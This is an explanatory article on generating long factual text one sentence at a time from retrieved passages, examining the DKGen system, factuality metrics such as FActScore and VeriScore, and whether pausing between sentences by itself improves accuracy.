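# Sentence-by-sentence generation from retrieved passages as a way to reduce factual errors in long text

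## How language models write long answers, and how their errors are counted

Sentence-by-sentence generation is a way for a language model to write a long factual text, such as a biography or an encyclopedia entry, with fewer invented facts. Normally, a search system finds passages relevant to the user's request, and the model writes the whole answer from them in one go. With this method, the model writes one sentence at a time. After each sentence, the system chooses passages for the next one, taking into account what the model has written so far.

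Qian, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Factual Accuracy in Text Generation through Dynamic Knowledge Selection*, built a system on this plan, DKGen, and expected it to improve accuracy in two ways. The model produces less text at each step, which they thought would reduce the role of chance, and each sentence gets passages that suit it. DKGen makes both changes at once, but a system could stop after every sentence and continue with the same passages. The two questions are therefore whether stopping after each sentence to choose new evidence makes a long answer more accurate and, if so, how much of the improvement comes from the stopping and how much from the new evidence.

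### One token at a time

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it takes in everything so far (the request, any passages, the unfinished answer) and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. One token goes onto the end of the text, and the computation starts again. For a request q, passages P and an answer made of tokens t₁ to tₙ, the probability of the whole answer is a product with one factor per token:

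p(t₁, …, tₙ | q, P) = p(t₁ | q, P) × p(t₂ | q, P, t₁) × … × p(tₙ | q, P, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

A decoding rule uses the probabilities to choose the next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same input gives the same output. Sampling draws a token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, after a setting called temperature sharpens or flattens them. Suppose a model has written "Joe Biden attended the University of" and gives "Delaware" a probability of 0.6, "Pennsylvania" 0.3 and a third name 0.1. Greedy decoding produces "Delaware" every time. Sampling produces "Pennsylvania" three times in ten at temperature 1 and about one time in five at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0, sampling is equivalent to greedy decoding.

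Greedy decoding removes the randomness from a model's output, but the output can still be wrong. If the model in this example had given its 0.6 probability to "Pennsylvania", greedy decoding would print the wrong university on every run. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) ran all their models at temperature zero in *HalluLens*, a benchmark from Meta, and describe this as established practice for tests of this kind. In one of their tasks, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, still supplied information about 66% of the non-existent medicines, animals, plants and bacteria. Bhardwaj, Kempe and Rudner (2026), in *Embedding Trust*, instead drew 10 to 20 answers to each prompt at temperature 0.7 and measured how far the answers differed in meaning. The more they differed, the less factual they tended to be.

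Each token a language model writes becomes input for the tokens after it, and ordinary decoding does not go back to correct mistakes, so an early error can shape the rest of a long text. *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) describes a model that got a historical figure's profession wrong and then wrote a whole biography to match, which was internally consistent but false. Several sampled biographies of the same person agreed closely with one another, but the model gave inconsistent answers when the researchers asked only about the profession in a separate session.

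### Errors against the world and errors against the passages

Researchers call a fluent but false statement a hallucination, but they disagree about what it must contradict to count as one. Bang and colleagues use the word only for output that conflicts with the model's training data or the text it was given. They treat conflict with the world as a separate problem, factuality. For example, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 might name Tokyo as the latest host of the Summer Olympics. By late 2024 that answer is out of date, but it agrees with the training data, so it is a factuality error and not a hallucination. If a document says the 2024 games took place on Mars and the user asks where they took place according to the document, the answer "Paris" is a hallucination because it contradicts the document, even though the games were held in Paris.

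In any system that writes from retrieved passages, factual accuracy is separate from grounding. A factual error is a false claim about the world, while a grounded sentence is one that follows from the passages supplied to the model, whether or not those passages are true. A model can ignore its passages and recall a correct date from training, which gives a true sentence that isn't grounded, or it can copy a mistake from a passage, which gives a grounded sentence that is false. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) reports a case of such copying by PerplexityAI, an assistant that answers from search results. PerplexityAI wrote that the 2014 film *Kick* brought Sajid Nadiadwala various awards for a first-time director, and Wikipedia contained the same wording. But a table in Wikipedia listed a single award, and the table was right.

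Better evidence for each sentence directly affects how well the retrieved passages support the answer. It reduces factual errors only to the extent that the passages are correct and the model sticks to them.

### Retrieving once

Single retrieval is the simplest form of retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model receives passages from a search system along with the user's request. The system searches once, using the request unchanged as the query, and puts the few top-ranked passages in front of the request. The model then writes the whole answer with those passages in view. *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) expresses this as y = LM([Dₓ, x]), where x is the request, Dₓ the documents that a search on x returns, and y the answer. *Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses 10 passages in its version, a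 fairly typical baseline.

The retrieved passages depend only on the input x. This is usually fine for a short factual question, because the question states what information the answer needs. Jiang and colleagues point out that a long answer needs information that the request does not reveal. In their example, the model is writing a text about Joe Biden, and a search for his name may well miss his education or the date he announced his presidential campaign.

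Suppose the search for Biden's name returns passages about his presidency and his years in the Senate. These passages support the opening sentences of the biography, but none mentions his education, the subject of the fourth sentence. The model still predicts each next token, now relying on what training left in its parameters, and may write that Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania (he attended the University of Delaware). Two sentences later, it may get the campaign date wrong for the same reason. A search for "Joe Biden education" would have found the right passage, but single retrieval searches only once.

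There are two ways to fix this. Fresh selection, which DKGen uses, collects a large pool of passages at the start and re-ranks it before each sentence. A passage about Biden's schooling that ranked sixtieth in a search for his name can then move to the top when the text reaches his schooling. This doesn't help if the passage isn't in the pool. Fresh retrieval runs a new search before each sentence.

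### Splitting an answer into claims

To learn whether either repair works, researchers have to measure the accuracy of a long text. They currently do this by breaking an answer into atomic claims, short statements that each carry one checkable piece of information, then looking up evidence for each claim and judging it separately. Marking whole answers right or wrong would be nearly useless, since most long answers contain some mistake. Even a sentence is too large a unit, because it often contains several pieces of information. Min and colleagues counted an average of 4.4 per ChatGPT sentence, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones.

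Min and colleagues established the usual method with FActScore. They chose 183 people with Wikipedia pages, asked each model for "a bio" of each person, and had annotators split the biographies into atomic facts and check each fact against English Wikipedia. A model's score is the share of facts in each biography that Wikipedia supports, averaged over its biographies. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which had search, 71.5%. Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so they also built an automatic version in which a language model splits the biographies into facts and judges each one against retrieved Wikipedia passages.

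The score measures only factual precision, not how much a biography covers. Min and colleagues acknowledge that support depends on the chosen source, and they check whether Wikipedia supports a fact rather than whether the fact is true. Every fact has equal weight, so a wrong birthplace lowers the score as much as a wrong film credit. The average excludes refusals, and ChatGPT declined 14% of the prompts.

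Jerry Wei and colleagues extended the approach beyond biographies in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024). They used GPT-4 to write LongFact, a set of prompts about particular objects or concepts on 38 topics. Their checker, SAFE, compares facts with Google search results instead of Wikipedia. According to *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), after splitting an answer into facts, SAFE rewrites each fact to make sense alone, with names in place of pronouns, and checks that it is relevant to the question. SAFE then writes a search query, runs the search and decides whether the results support the fact.

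SAFE and FActScore both try to verify everything in a text. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) argue in *VERISCORE* that much of what a model writes cannot be verified, and that splitting text into claims can go too far. They found that SAFE extracted "3.2 is a number" as a fact to check. It also produced four overlapping claims from one remark about Longwood House, the first being that Longwood House is a place. Trivial and overlapping claims like these distort any percentage computed from them.

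VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, which are statements of a single event or state with the details of time and place needed to identify it. A language model goes through the answer one sentence at a time, with up to three sentences before and one after for context, and skips advice, opinion and fiction. Each claim then serves as a Google query, and a model judges the claim against up to ten results. VeriScore's claims are larger than FActScore's. VeriScore treats "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California, U.S." as one claim, all of whose parts need support, while FActScore's rule would break it into about three. If the year is wrong, VeriScore counts zero out of one claim as supported, while FActScore might count two out of three.

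VeriScore's verdicts are "supported" and "unsupported", and the second label covers a good deal. When Song and colleagues had people judge 320 claims against search results, the results supported 55% and contradicted under 3%. The remaining 42% were inconclusive, mostly because no result mentioned some part of the claim. One claim held that Japanese people had met tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, and a long search found nothing for it or against it. VeriScore puts such claims together with the false ones. A precision of 0.80 therefore does not mean that a fifth of the claims are wrong. It means that the checker could not confirm a fifth of them. (How often the automatic checkers agree with human judges is a separate matter, which the benchmark comparisons take up.)

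Scoring answers this way is expensive. Song and colleagues paid $1,038 to score 400 answers with commercial models before they trained free substitutes. Later checkers mostly try to reduce the cost. *VeriFastScore* (2025) builds on VeriScore and, according to *ElementCheck* (2026), trains one small model to extract and verify all the claims in roughly a single pass. FaStFact extracts claims from larger chunks of text and skips the search for evidence when the model is already confident about a claim.

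### Precision, recall and the length of the answer

A model can get perfect precision by writing one safe sentence. To prevent this, SAFE and VeriScore add a measure of recall. Let N be the number of claims in an answer, S the number that the evidence supports, and K the number of supported claims that a full answer should contain. Then:

- factual precision P = S / N
- factual recall R = min(S / K, 1)
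- F1 = 2PR / (P + R), the harmonic mean of the two, or 0 if S = 0

A model's VeriScore on a set of prompts is its average F1 over them. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so an answer needs both to be high to score well. There is no list of the facts that a biography ought to contain, so recall is calculated using a number, K, instead. Researchers usually set K to the median number of claims that the tested models produced on prompts of that type.

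Chen and colleagues used K = 43 for biographies. With that value, a cautious answer with 20 claims, 18 of them supported, has a precision of 0.90, a recall of 18/43, or 0.42, and an F1 of 0.57. A fuller answer with 50 claims, 40 of them supported, has a lower precision of 0.80, but its recall is 0.93 and its F1 is 0.86. The fuller answer scores much higher on F1 even though it contains ten unsupported claims and the cautious one contains two.

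As long as S is below K, the formula reduces to F1 = 2S / (N + K). Adding a claim then raises F1, on average, if the chance that the claim is supported exceeds half the current F1. For the cautious answer, that threshold is 0.29, but the claim raises precision only if its chance exceeds 0.90. Leaving out claims whose chance falls between these figures therefore tends to raise precision and lower F1. This particularly affects sentence-by-sentence systems, because many of them check each sentence and can drop doubtful ones. Once an answer has K supported claims, recall is at its maximum, and another claim raises F1 only if it is more likely to be supported than the average claim already there.

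Song and colleagues saw this effect when they tested two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, one averaging about 16 sentences per answer and the other under 9. The version with shorter answers averaged 43.5 on VeriScore (written as a percentage), against 56.0 for the other, and they attributed its low score to lost recall. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme case in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, where they retrained one base model with five published methods for improving factuality. One method left the model writing one-sentence biographies with 0.4 supported claims on average. It had the highest precision in the comparison, 0.37 against 0.35 for the base model, but its recall was 0.02 against 0.47, and its F1 was the lowest.

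F1 has its own weakness, which is that K is a convention. Song and colleagues had K = 26 for biographies, and Amatya and colleagues fixed it at 20. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, take the median of supported claims only, not of all claims, which makes K smaller still for the same answers. The choice can reverse a ranking. Here are the F1 scores of the two example answers under three published values:

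| K for biographies | 18 of 20 claims supported | 40 of 50 claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| 43 (Chen and colleagues) | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| 26 (Song and colleagues) | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| 20 (Amatya and colleagues) | 0.90 | 0.89 |

Amatya and colleagues found that changing K moved F1 by more than 0.1 on identical answers. When they rechecked biography claims against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about twenty points and the methods' ranking changed. Scores from two papers are therefore hard to compare, even when both report "VeriScore on biographies". Comparisons within one paper, with one K and one source of evidence, are much safer.

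VeriScore also gives credit for supported claims that are irrelevant to the question. About two fifths of the long answers that Amatya and colleagues examined contained such claims, and filtering them out lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on general instructions. So an answer's F1 may be low only because the answer is short, or high partly because of filler. The most useful reports give precision, recall and the number of claims together.

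Retrieved passages raise these scores much more on some prompts than on others. When Luo and colleagues gave retrieved passages to Qwen3-14B, an open model, its F1 rose from 43.5 to 87.6 on biographies and from 70.7 to 81.8 on FAVA, a set of broader information-seeking questions. The smaller Qwen3-8B gained only two points on FAVA. A person's name probably makes an unusually good search query, which would explain some of the gap. If so, a method that picks new evidence for every sentence has more room to improve scores on broad questions than on biographies, which researchers use most often for testing.

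## DKGen: selecting passages anew for every sentence

DKGen writes the opening section of a Wikipedia-style article from passages found on the web. Its closest predecessor is ReGen, which largely the same researchers, at Renmin University of China and Huawei, published earlier in 2023. ReGen receives five passages and writes the whole text in one pass. According to Qian and colleagues, this lets irrelevant passages contaminate the text, which also becomes more random as it gets longer.

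### What goes wrong in one pass

A one-pass model attends to all its passages while it produces every token, so material from an irrelevant passage can end up in any sentence. *WebBrain* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of this, in which ReGen had to write an article on the law school of Makerere University in Uganda. The search returned pages about tuition fees, a fire, a strike and a refugee project, most of which concern the university and not the law school. With one passage, ReGen wrote a single correct sentence. With four, it called John Sentamu the retired archbishop of Nairobi, although the passage had "York" and mentioned Kenya only in connection with a novelist earlier in the same sentence. With five, it called Juvénal Habyarimana, who was president of Rwanda, a former president of Tanzania.

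In a test on 100 queries, ReGen's text was on average more than twice as long with five passages as with one. One automatic measure of factuality fell from 53.5 to 48.7, and another rose only from 10.9 to 12.6. The extra passages therefore did not clearly make the text more accurate.

The evidence for growing randomness is weaker. Qian and colleagues write that the randomness of sampling may increase as the output gets longer, citing *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation* (Lee, Ping and colleagues, 2022). But Lee and colleagues describe randomness that sampling adds uniformly at every step. They suspect that it does more harm late in a sentence than at the start, which is a claim about position within a sentence rather than the length of the whole text.

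Besides the shorter target and the better-suited passages, DKGen claims a third remedy, a known source for each sentence. The system supplies specific passages for each sentence, so it can attach the right reference marks. ReGen already wrote reference marks, but its decoder used all the passages at once, which made the true source of a sentence hard to identify. ReGen therefore needed a correction step that moved each mark to the passage sharing the most words with the sentence.

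### The loop

Let q be the query, P the pool of retrieved passages and T₁:ᵢ₋₁ the text before sentence i. DKGen first chooses a subset Pᵢ of the pool and then writes the sentence sᵢ:

Pᵢ = arg max Prob(Pᵢ | q, T₁:ᵢ₋₁), over subsets of P

sᵢ = arg max p(s | q, Pᵢ, T₁:ᵢ₋₁), over possible sentences s

In the experiments, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Search a corpus of 204 million passages with the query and keep the top 20.
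2. Score each of the 20 for its relevance to the query and to the text so far.
3. Keep the best passage, and also the second best if its score is above 0.8.
4. Write one sentence of at most 64 tokens from the query, the text so far and the kept passages.
5. Add the sentence and its reference marks to the text, then go back to step 2. Stop once the text has used five passages.

DKGen searches only once, in step 1, and then selects passages for each sentence from that fixed pool. Qian and colleagues kept the pool fixed for speed, and they suggest a retriever that also considers the text so far as future work. Their description of the method mentions a pool of 100 passages, but their experiments used 20, so DKGen could not select a passage that ranked sixtieth in the search.

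The score in step 2 is a sum of two probabilities:

score(p) = Prob(p | q) + Prob(p | T₁:ᵢ₋₁)

DKGen computes both terms with BART, a 2019 language model whose encoder turns input text into vectors and whose decoder writes text from them. The encoder processes the query and one passage together to produce a vector h. A small neural network turns each h into a number, and a softmax function turns the numbers for the 20 passages into probabilities that add up to 1. These probabilities are Prob(p | q), which DKGen computes once per article. For the other term, the encoder turns the text so far into a vector t, and DKGen applies the softmax to the products h·t/√d, where d is the number of entries in each vector. It recomputes this term before every sentence.

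In an example with invented numbers, DKGen has three passages about an Indian district, covering its location, population and steel industry, with query scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. It writes the first sentence from the location passage. The passages then score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 against that sentence, which brings their sums to 0.7, 0.8 and 0.5, so DKGen selects the population passage next. If the 0.8 threshold for adding a second passage applies to this sum, the location passage misses it at 0.7. That threshold would be hard to meet. Each set of scores consists of probabilities that add up to 1, so the sums add up to 2, and a second passage can exceed 0.8 only when the top two sums total more than 1.6.

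The formula does not reward a passage for containing new information. Qian and colleagues describe the comparison with earlier text as a filter that removes off-topic passages, and a passage that repeats what the article already covers would easily pass such a filter. If anything leads the model to add new information, it is the training.

### The three losses

To train DKGen, Qian and colleagues split Wikipedia articles into sentences. Each training example contains the query, the sentences before the target, the target sentence, a passage that supports it and a random passage that doesn't. Training minimizes three numbers, called losses, each of which serves a different goal.

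The generation loss is the usual one for language models. For a target sentence with tokens s₁, s₂ and so on, and all the inputs together written as x, it is

L_gen = −Σₙ log p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁, x)

It is small when the model gives high probability to the words that Wikipedia's editors actually wrote.

The ranking loss penalizes the model when the random passage scores close to or above the supporting one. Since the supporting passage supports the next sentence rather than those already written, this loss can train the encoder to predict which passage tends to follow a given text. This training may partly make up for the lack of a reward for novelty.

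The attention distillation loss concerns how the decoder uses its passages. While it writes, the decoder spreads its attention over the input, and averaging these weights gives each passage j a share aⱼ. The relevance scores give a share rⱼ. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

L_kd = Σⱼ rⱼ (log rⱼ − log aⱼ)

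The equation in the paper omits the logarithm on the attention term, presumably by mistake. If the relevance shares of two passages are 0.9 and 0.1 and the decoder attends to both equally, the loss is about 0.37. It falls to zero when attention also splits 0.9 to 0.1. The direct benefit is limited when DKGen keeps only one passage, because no other passage can draw attention away from it.

The total loss is L = αL_gen + (1 − α)(L_rank + L_kd), where α sets the balance between L_gen and the other two losses. Training still differs from use because the earlier sentences are real Wikipedia text in training but DKGen's own output, including its mistakes, in use. Both the next passage and the next sentence depend on those earlier sentences.

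### Durg district

Qian and colleagues illustrate the result with the query "Durg district". Wikipedia's article places the district in the Indian state of Chhattisgarh, gives its area as 2,238 km² and describes it as the state's second most populous district as of 2011. It also mentions religious sites and the steel plant at Bhilai.

ChatGPT, given no passages, wrote five sentences. It gave the area as 2,676 km², which contradicts the article, and the population as about 3 million. The 2011 census counted 3.3 million people within the district's borders at the time, but 1.7 million within its later, smaller borders, so the population figure is roughly right for the old borders but badly wrong for the new ones. The remaining sentences, about agriculture and paddy fields, are too general to check easily.

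DKGen wrote three sentences. The first puts the district in Chhattisgarh "on the east bank of the river Shivnath" and cites passage 2. The second ranks it as the second most populous district after Raipur and cites passages 1 and 3. The third mentions the region's large steel plants and cites passage 4. The citations let a reader trace each sentence to its sources, and they show that DKGen selected different passages as the topic moved from location to population to industry.

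The first sentence of DKGen's text may well attach a fact about the city of Durg to the district, however, since the city is what lies just east of the Shivnath. DKGen is meant to prevent this kind of mix-up. Choosing one passage keeps other passages out of a sentence, but it doesn't help if the chosen passage is about something with a similar name. DKGen's text also leaves out the area, the headquarters and the religious sites.

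A reference mark shows which passage DKGen supplied for the sentence. The passage may not support the whole sentence, because the model can still add something from memory, and DKGen doesn't check for this. A later system, *Attributable by Construction* (2026), also writes sentences from evidence selected beforehand, but then tests whether the cited text supports each atomic claim in the sentence.

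### Results on WebBrain

WebBrain is a dataset that pairs English Wikipedia articles with the web pages they cite. The query is an article's title, and the target text is its first section. Qian, Zhu and colleagues built 12.3 million training examples and 24,546 test examples. The target texts average only 109 tokens, a handful of sentences, so WebBrain is a weak test of claims about long text.

The experiments compared DKGen with ReGen and FiD (Fusion-in-Decoder), an older design that encodes each passage separately and lets the decoder attend to all of them. All three are built on BART. The experiments also tested the 2023 version of ChatGPT with and without the retrieved passages. In the table, "-L" marks the larger version of a model.

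| System | ROUGE-L | BARTScore | FactScore | TripleScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD-L | 20.64 | −4.414 | 10.56 | 19.56 |
| ReGen-L | 22.00 | −4.303 | 12.25 | 20.33 |
| ChatGPT | 19.56 | −4.280 | 10.64 | 19.21 |
| ChatGPT with references | 19.35 | −4.320 | 11.98 | 22.87 |
| DKGen-L | 23.57 | −4.452 | 13.01 | 26.43 |

ROUGE-L measures word overlap with the Wikipedia text. BARTScore uses BART's probabilities to measure closeness in meaning, and values nearer zero are better. DKGen-L leads on both factuality measures, by 0.76 points over ReGen-L on FactScore and by 3.56 over ChatGPT with references on TripleScore, but it comes last of the five on BARTScore. The smaller DKGen also beats every competitor on factuality, scoring 12.84 on FactScore and 24.76 on TripleScore.

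Retrieval quality matters about as much as the generation method, at least on FactScore. When Qian and colleagues replaced SPLADE, their trained search model, with each of two other retrievers, the smaller DKGen's FactScore fell from 12.84 to 12.06 and 11.90. Either drop is larger than DKGen-L's lead over ReGen-L. DKGen's lead on TripleScore is more robust, since the smaller model still scored 23.88 with the weakest retriever, above both sizes of ReGen.

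### What the two factuality scores measure

Both of DKGen's factuality scores come from Heo's *FactSumm* (2021), a software package for checking summaries against a source text. For the FactScore in this table, one model finds the names, dates and places in each text, and another labels relations between them, such as "date of birth" or "employee of". The score is the share of the generated text's relations that also occur in the source. This is a different measure from the FActScore of Min and colleagues, which splits a text into atomic claims and looks up evidence for them.

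An example in the package's documentation shows how rough this is. The source text describes Lionel Messi as an Argentine born on 24 June 1987 who captains Barcelona and Argentina. The summary describes him as a Spaniard born on 24 August 1997 who captains Barcelona and Spain. *FactSumm* extracts seven relations from the summary and finds four of them in the source, so the summary scores 0.57 despite getting his nationality, birth date and national team wrong. Two of the four state the same fact in opposite directions, that Messi plays for Barcelona. A third links Barcelona to Spain, and the fourth lists Messi as a leading member of an organization called "Spanish".

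TripleScore uses looser units, which are triples of subject, relation and object that a program called OpenIE takes directly from the wording. OpenIE extracts different triples from "Obama was born in Hawaii" and "Hawaii is the birthplace of Obama" and doesn't recognize that they mean the same, so Heo warns that the score may be unstable. The absolute values also deserve little weight, because a FactScore of 13 means that 13% of the relations had a match, not that 87% of what DKGen wrote is false.

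Wording-based matching favours a system that copies. Qian and colleagues increase this advantage by counting a statement as correct if either the Wikipedia text or the reference passages support it. ReGen's scores give a rough estimate of the effect. The WebBrain and DKGen papers report identical values for the larger model, ReGen-L, on three other measures (27.81 on BLEU-1, another measure of word overlap, 22.00 on ROUGE-L and −4.303 on BARTScore), so they very likely scored the same texts. Its TripleScore was 13.68 when only the Wikipedia text counted and 20.33 when the passages counted too, an increase of about half. DKGen has no published score against the Wikipedia text alone, so it is unknown how much of its six-point lead over ReGen-L would remain under that stricter comparison.

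Counting support from the passages is defensible, since a true fact can easily be missing from Wikipedia's first section. But this mainly measures grounding, and copying is the easiest way to be grounded. Training on WebBrain encourages copying, because its makers kept only references that shared enough words with the sentence citing them, then took the passage with the highest overlap from each page. They also used word overlap to assign passages to uncited sentences. Given an obituary of the British trade unionist Charles Lovell, ReGen copied word for word that he was "never happy there and returned to construction as soon as he was able". Such copied clauses would all count as correct. ReGen also gave him false dates of birth and death.

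ChatGPT had no such training and tends to paraphrase, so some of its deficit on TripleScore may come from phrasing rather than false statements.

### Which part of DKGen helps

The setup gave DKGen some other advantages. It chose from the top 20 passages, while the competing systems received only the top five. Those systems could write up to 256 tokens, whereas DKGen had a limit of 64 tokens per sentence and its text ended after five passages. Both factuality scores measure precision, which a system can raise by stopping early, and Qian and colleagues don't report output lengths.

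DKGen performed worse when any one of four parts was removed: the passage selection, the attention distillation, the previous text as an input to the writer, or the comparison of passages with the previous text. Removing the previous text from the input caused the largest drop, and removing the passage selection also caused a large drop.

Removing the previous text predictably lowers the scores, because a model that writes one sentence at a time without seeing the earlier ones could produce the same opening sentence again and again. Its scores would then fall whether or not sentence-by-sentence generation makes text more accurate.

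Removing the selection is more informative. This version of DKGen still stops after each sentence but uses all the passages every time, and it does clearly worse, which supports the claim that choosing a few good passages helps. The size of the effect is harder to trust, because DKGen was trained on examples with one supporting passage and one random one, and a full set of passages is very different from that. A version trained on the full set might have shown a smaller drop.

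None of the four varies only the length of the target. Measuring the effect of stopping after each sentence would require two versions of the same model with the same fixed passages, one writing sentence by sentence and the other in a single pass. The version without selection could serve as the first, but Qian and colleagues didn't train the second. FiD comes closest, but it differs from DKGen in its training, losses and number of passages. DKGen's results therefore give some support to selecting passages for each sentence but don't test the effect of a shorter target. Qian and colleagues also don't report their decoding rule. If DKGen used beam search, as ReGen did, a shorter target had no sampling randomness to reduce, because beam search doesn't sample.

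### Speed

Stopping after every sentence sounds slow, but Qian and colleagues argue that it need not be, for two reasons.

One advantage of DKGen is that its decoder does less work, because it attends to one or two passages instead of many. The saving is smaller than the paper suggests. The paper puts the decoder's cost at roughly the square of the input length, but in a model like BART, the decoder's attention to the passages grows only in proportion to their length. Going from five passages to one therefore cuts that part of the work to a fifth, rather than the twenty-fifth that a quadratic cost would imply. DKGen also has to encode 20 passages before choosing among them, and to re-encode the growing text before each sentence.

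The other reason is mistaken, because the computation beam search needs grows linearly with the length of the text. Qian and colleagues put it at about kⁿ, where k is the beam width and n the length, and conclude that many short texts need much less computation than one long text. But beam search avoids exponential growth. At each step it extends the k best partial texts by every possible token, then discards all but the best k. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the computation as O(k|V|n), where |V| is the size of the vocabulary, and *Best-First Beam Search* (2020) proves a bound of O(nk|V| log k). In exhaustive search, which compares every possible text, the computation does grow exponentially, as |V|ⁿ.

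With a beam width of 5 and a text of 100 tokens, kⁿ has 70 digits, while beam search extends about 500 partial texts. It still extends about 500 if the text is divided into four sentences of 25 tokens, so the division by itself does not reduce the number here.

DKGen was faster than FiD and ReGen in the measured times. The smaller version took 531 milliseconds per query, against 879 for FiD and 1,096 for ReGen. The larger took 1,310, against 1,453 and 1,565. However, plain BART took 1,125 milliseconds with no passages, longer than FiD took with five, so the amount of input clearly isn't the main influence on these times. Output length is a likely candidate, and DKGen may be fast partly because it writes less.

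### The cost in coherence

Qian and colleagues report, without giving figures, that human evaluation suggested DKGen's text is less coherent than text written in one pass. They also take its weak BARTScore as a sign that its fluency and coherence could improve. This is probably because DKGen optimizes one sentence at a time, can change its evidence completely from one sentence to the next, and never plans the article as a whole or revises it at the end. They also name the fixed rules for how many passages to use as a limitation, because these may stop the model from combining enough sources.

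Unlike DKGen, the system in *Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) selects the evidence for every sentence before it writes the first. A model marks the relevant spans in a set of documents and groups them into an ordered plan, with one group per sentence. It then writes each sentence based on that sentence's group of spans and all the sentences before it. Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues found that including the earlier sentences improved coherence.

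They compared this with ordinary one-pass writing by Google's Gemini. ROUGE-L fell from 19.0 to 16.7 on summarizing several documents but rose from 33.1 to 35.8 on answering questions. They also tried a version that starts from selected spans but plans and writes all the sentences in a single response, then smooths them into a final text. It scored higher than writing sentences separately on both tasks, with 19.5 on summaries and 38.6 on questions. ROUGE-L measures overlap with a reference text, not coherence, and the smoothing step may account for some of the gain. Still, the summary score recovered when the model could write the sentences together, which suggests that the loss came from writing them separately and not from narrowing the evidence.

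## What a shorter decoding target can and cannot make more determinate

Qian and colleagues expect a shorter target, such as a single sentence, to "increase the determinacy of the sampling process" and so make the text more accurate. They don't define determinacy, but they seem to argue that writing a long text involves more random choices than writing a short one, and that random choices cause factual errors. By this reasoning, a model that writes one sentence at a time should make fewer errors than one that writes everything in one pass.

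A model makes just as many choices writing a ten-sentence article whether or not it stops after each sentence, so this conclusion doesn't follow even if both premises are true. Stopping can still help, but only if the system uses the stop, for example to choose better passages or check the last sentence.

### What "determinate" could mean

An output is determinate to the extent that the inputs fix it. Entropy is the usual measure of how much they leave open. It is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. For tokens with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, entropy in bits is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. In the earlier example about Joe Biden's university, the three names had probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the entropy was 1.30 bits. If a passage about his schooling raises the probability of "Delaware" to 0.98 and leaves 0.01 for each of the others, the entropy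 falls to 0.16 bits.

"More determinate" could mean any of four things:

- Less uncertainty per token. The model's next-token probabilities have lower entropy on average.
- Less uncertainty over the whole text. This is the sum over all the tokens, so it normally grows with length even if each choice stays equally uncertain.
- Less variation between samples. The model gives similar answers when it receives the same request repeatedly. Greedy decoding removes this variation completely, whatever the entropy.
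- Fewer acceptable continuations. Many sentences could truthfully open a biography, but only one year can truthfully follow "She was born in". This depends on the facts and the text so far, and not on the model's probabilities.

A text can be determinate in the first three ways and still be false. A single sentence has less total uncertainty than ten because it is shorter, but the model still has to generate the other nine, and each adds its own uncertainty.

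### Why a pause changes nothing by itself

The probability of an answer is a product with one factor per token, and these factors can be grouped by sentence. If x stands for the request and the passages, a text T with sentences s₁ to sₘ has the probability

p(T | x) = p(s₁ | x) × p(s₂ | x, s₁) × … × p(sₘ | x, s₁, …, sₘ₋₁)

A system that stops after each sentence and continues from the text so far samples from exactly these factors, one after another. If the model, the passages and the token-by-token sampling rule stay the same, every possible text is therefore as likely with the pauses as without them. Uncertainty adds up in the same way. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, use this rule, the chain rule for entropy, to measure the uncertainty of whole outputs:

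H(T | x) = H(s₁ | x) + H(s₂ | x, s₁) + … + H(sₘ | x, s₁, …, sₘ₋₁)

If each of ten sentences contributes 20 bits, the text has 200 bits of uncertainty, paused or not.

Suppose each sentence in a ten-sentence text has a 5% chance of containing an error, independently of the others. The chance that all ten are correct is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Pausing after each sentence doesn't change the 5% chance of error, so it doesn't change the 60% either. Real errors are not independent, because an early mistake can shape later sentences, but pausing would still not change the text's accuracy.

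The example also supports part of the first premise. Generating a longer text involves more choices, so the text is less likely to be free of errors. But factual precision measures the share of sentences that are correct, and in the example the expected share is 95% at any length. If precision falls as answers get longer, the later sentences must be less accurate than the earlier ones, and the number of choices alone can't explain that.

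By the same reasoning, greedy decoding produces the same text whether or not it stops along the way. But a system can break the conditions by accident. For example, asking a chat model for "the next sentence" is a different prompt from asking it for a biography, and the model may respond differently.

Resampling a model's continuation from an ordinary prefix with the same settings should leave average accuracy unchanged, because the new continuation has the same distribution as the original. Yang and colleagues nevertheless found that accuracy dropped sharply when they cut off a model's answers to exam questions at the 25th or the 200th token and sampled a new continuation. They conclude that the model had committed itself to its original path, but something besides the interruption probably differed, such as the choice of prefixes, the settings or the way the cut text went back into the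 model.

DKGen doesn't meet the conditions either. It is trained on single sentences, so it is a different model from one trained on whole texts, and it receives the earlier sentences through the encoder instead of the decoder. The chain rule therefore allows DKGen to be more accurate than a one-pass model, but only because of its training, its passages or some other difference. DKGen's experiments don't isolate the effect of the shorter target.

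### What a pause makes possible

During a pause, a system can give the model different passages, run a new search, check the last sentence and have the model replace it, or end the text. Each of these changes the probabilities in the product above.

If choosing new passages for each sentence cuts the error rate in the example from 5% to 2%, the probability that all ten sentences are correct is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%.

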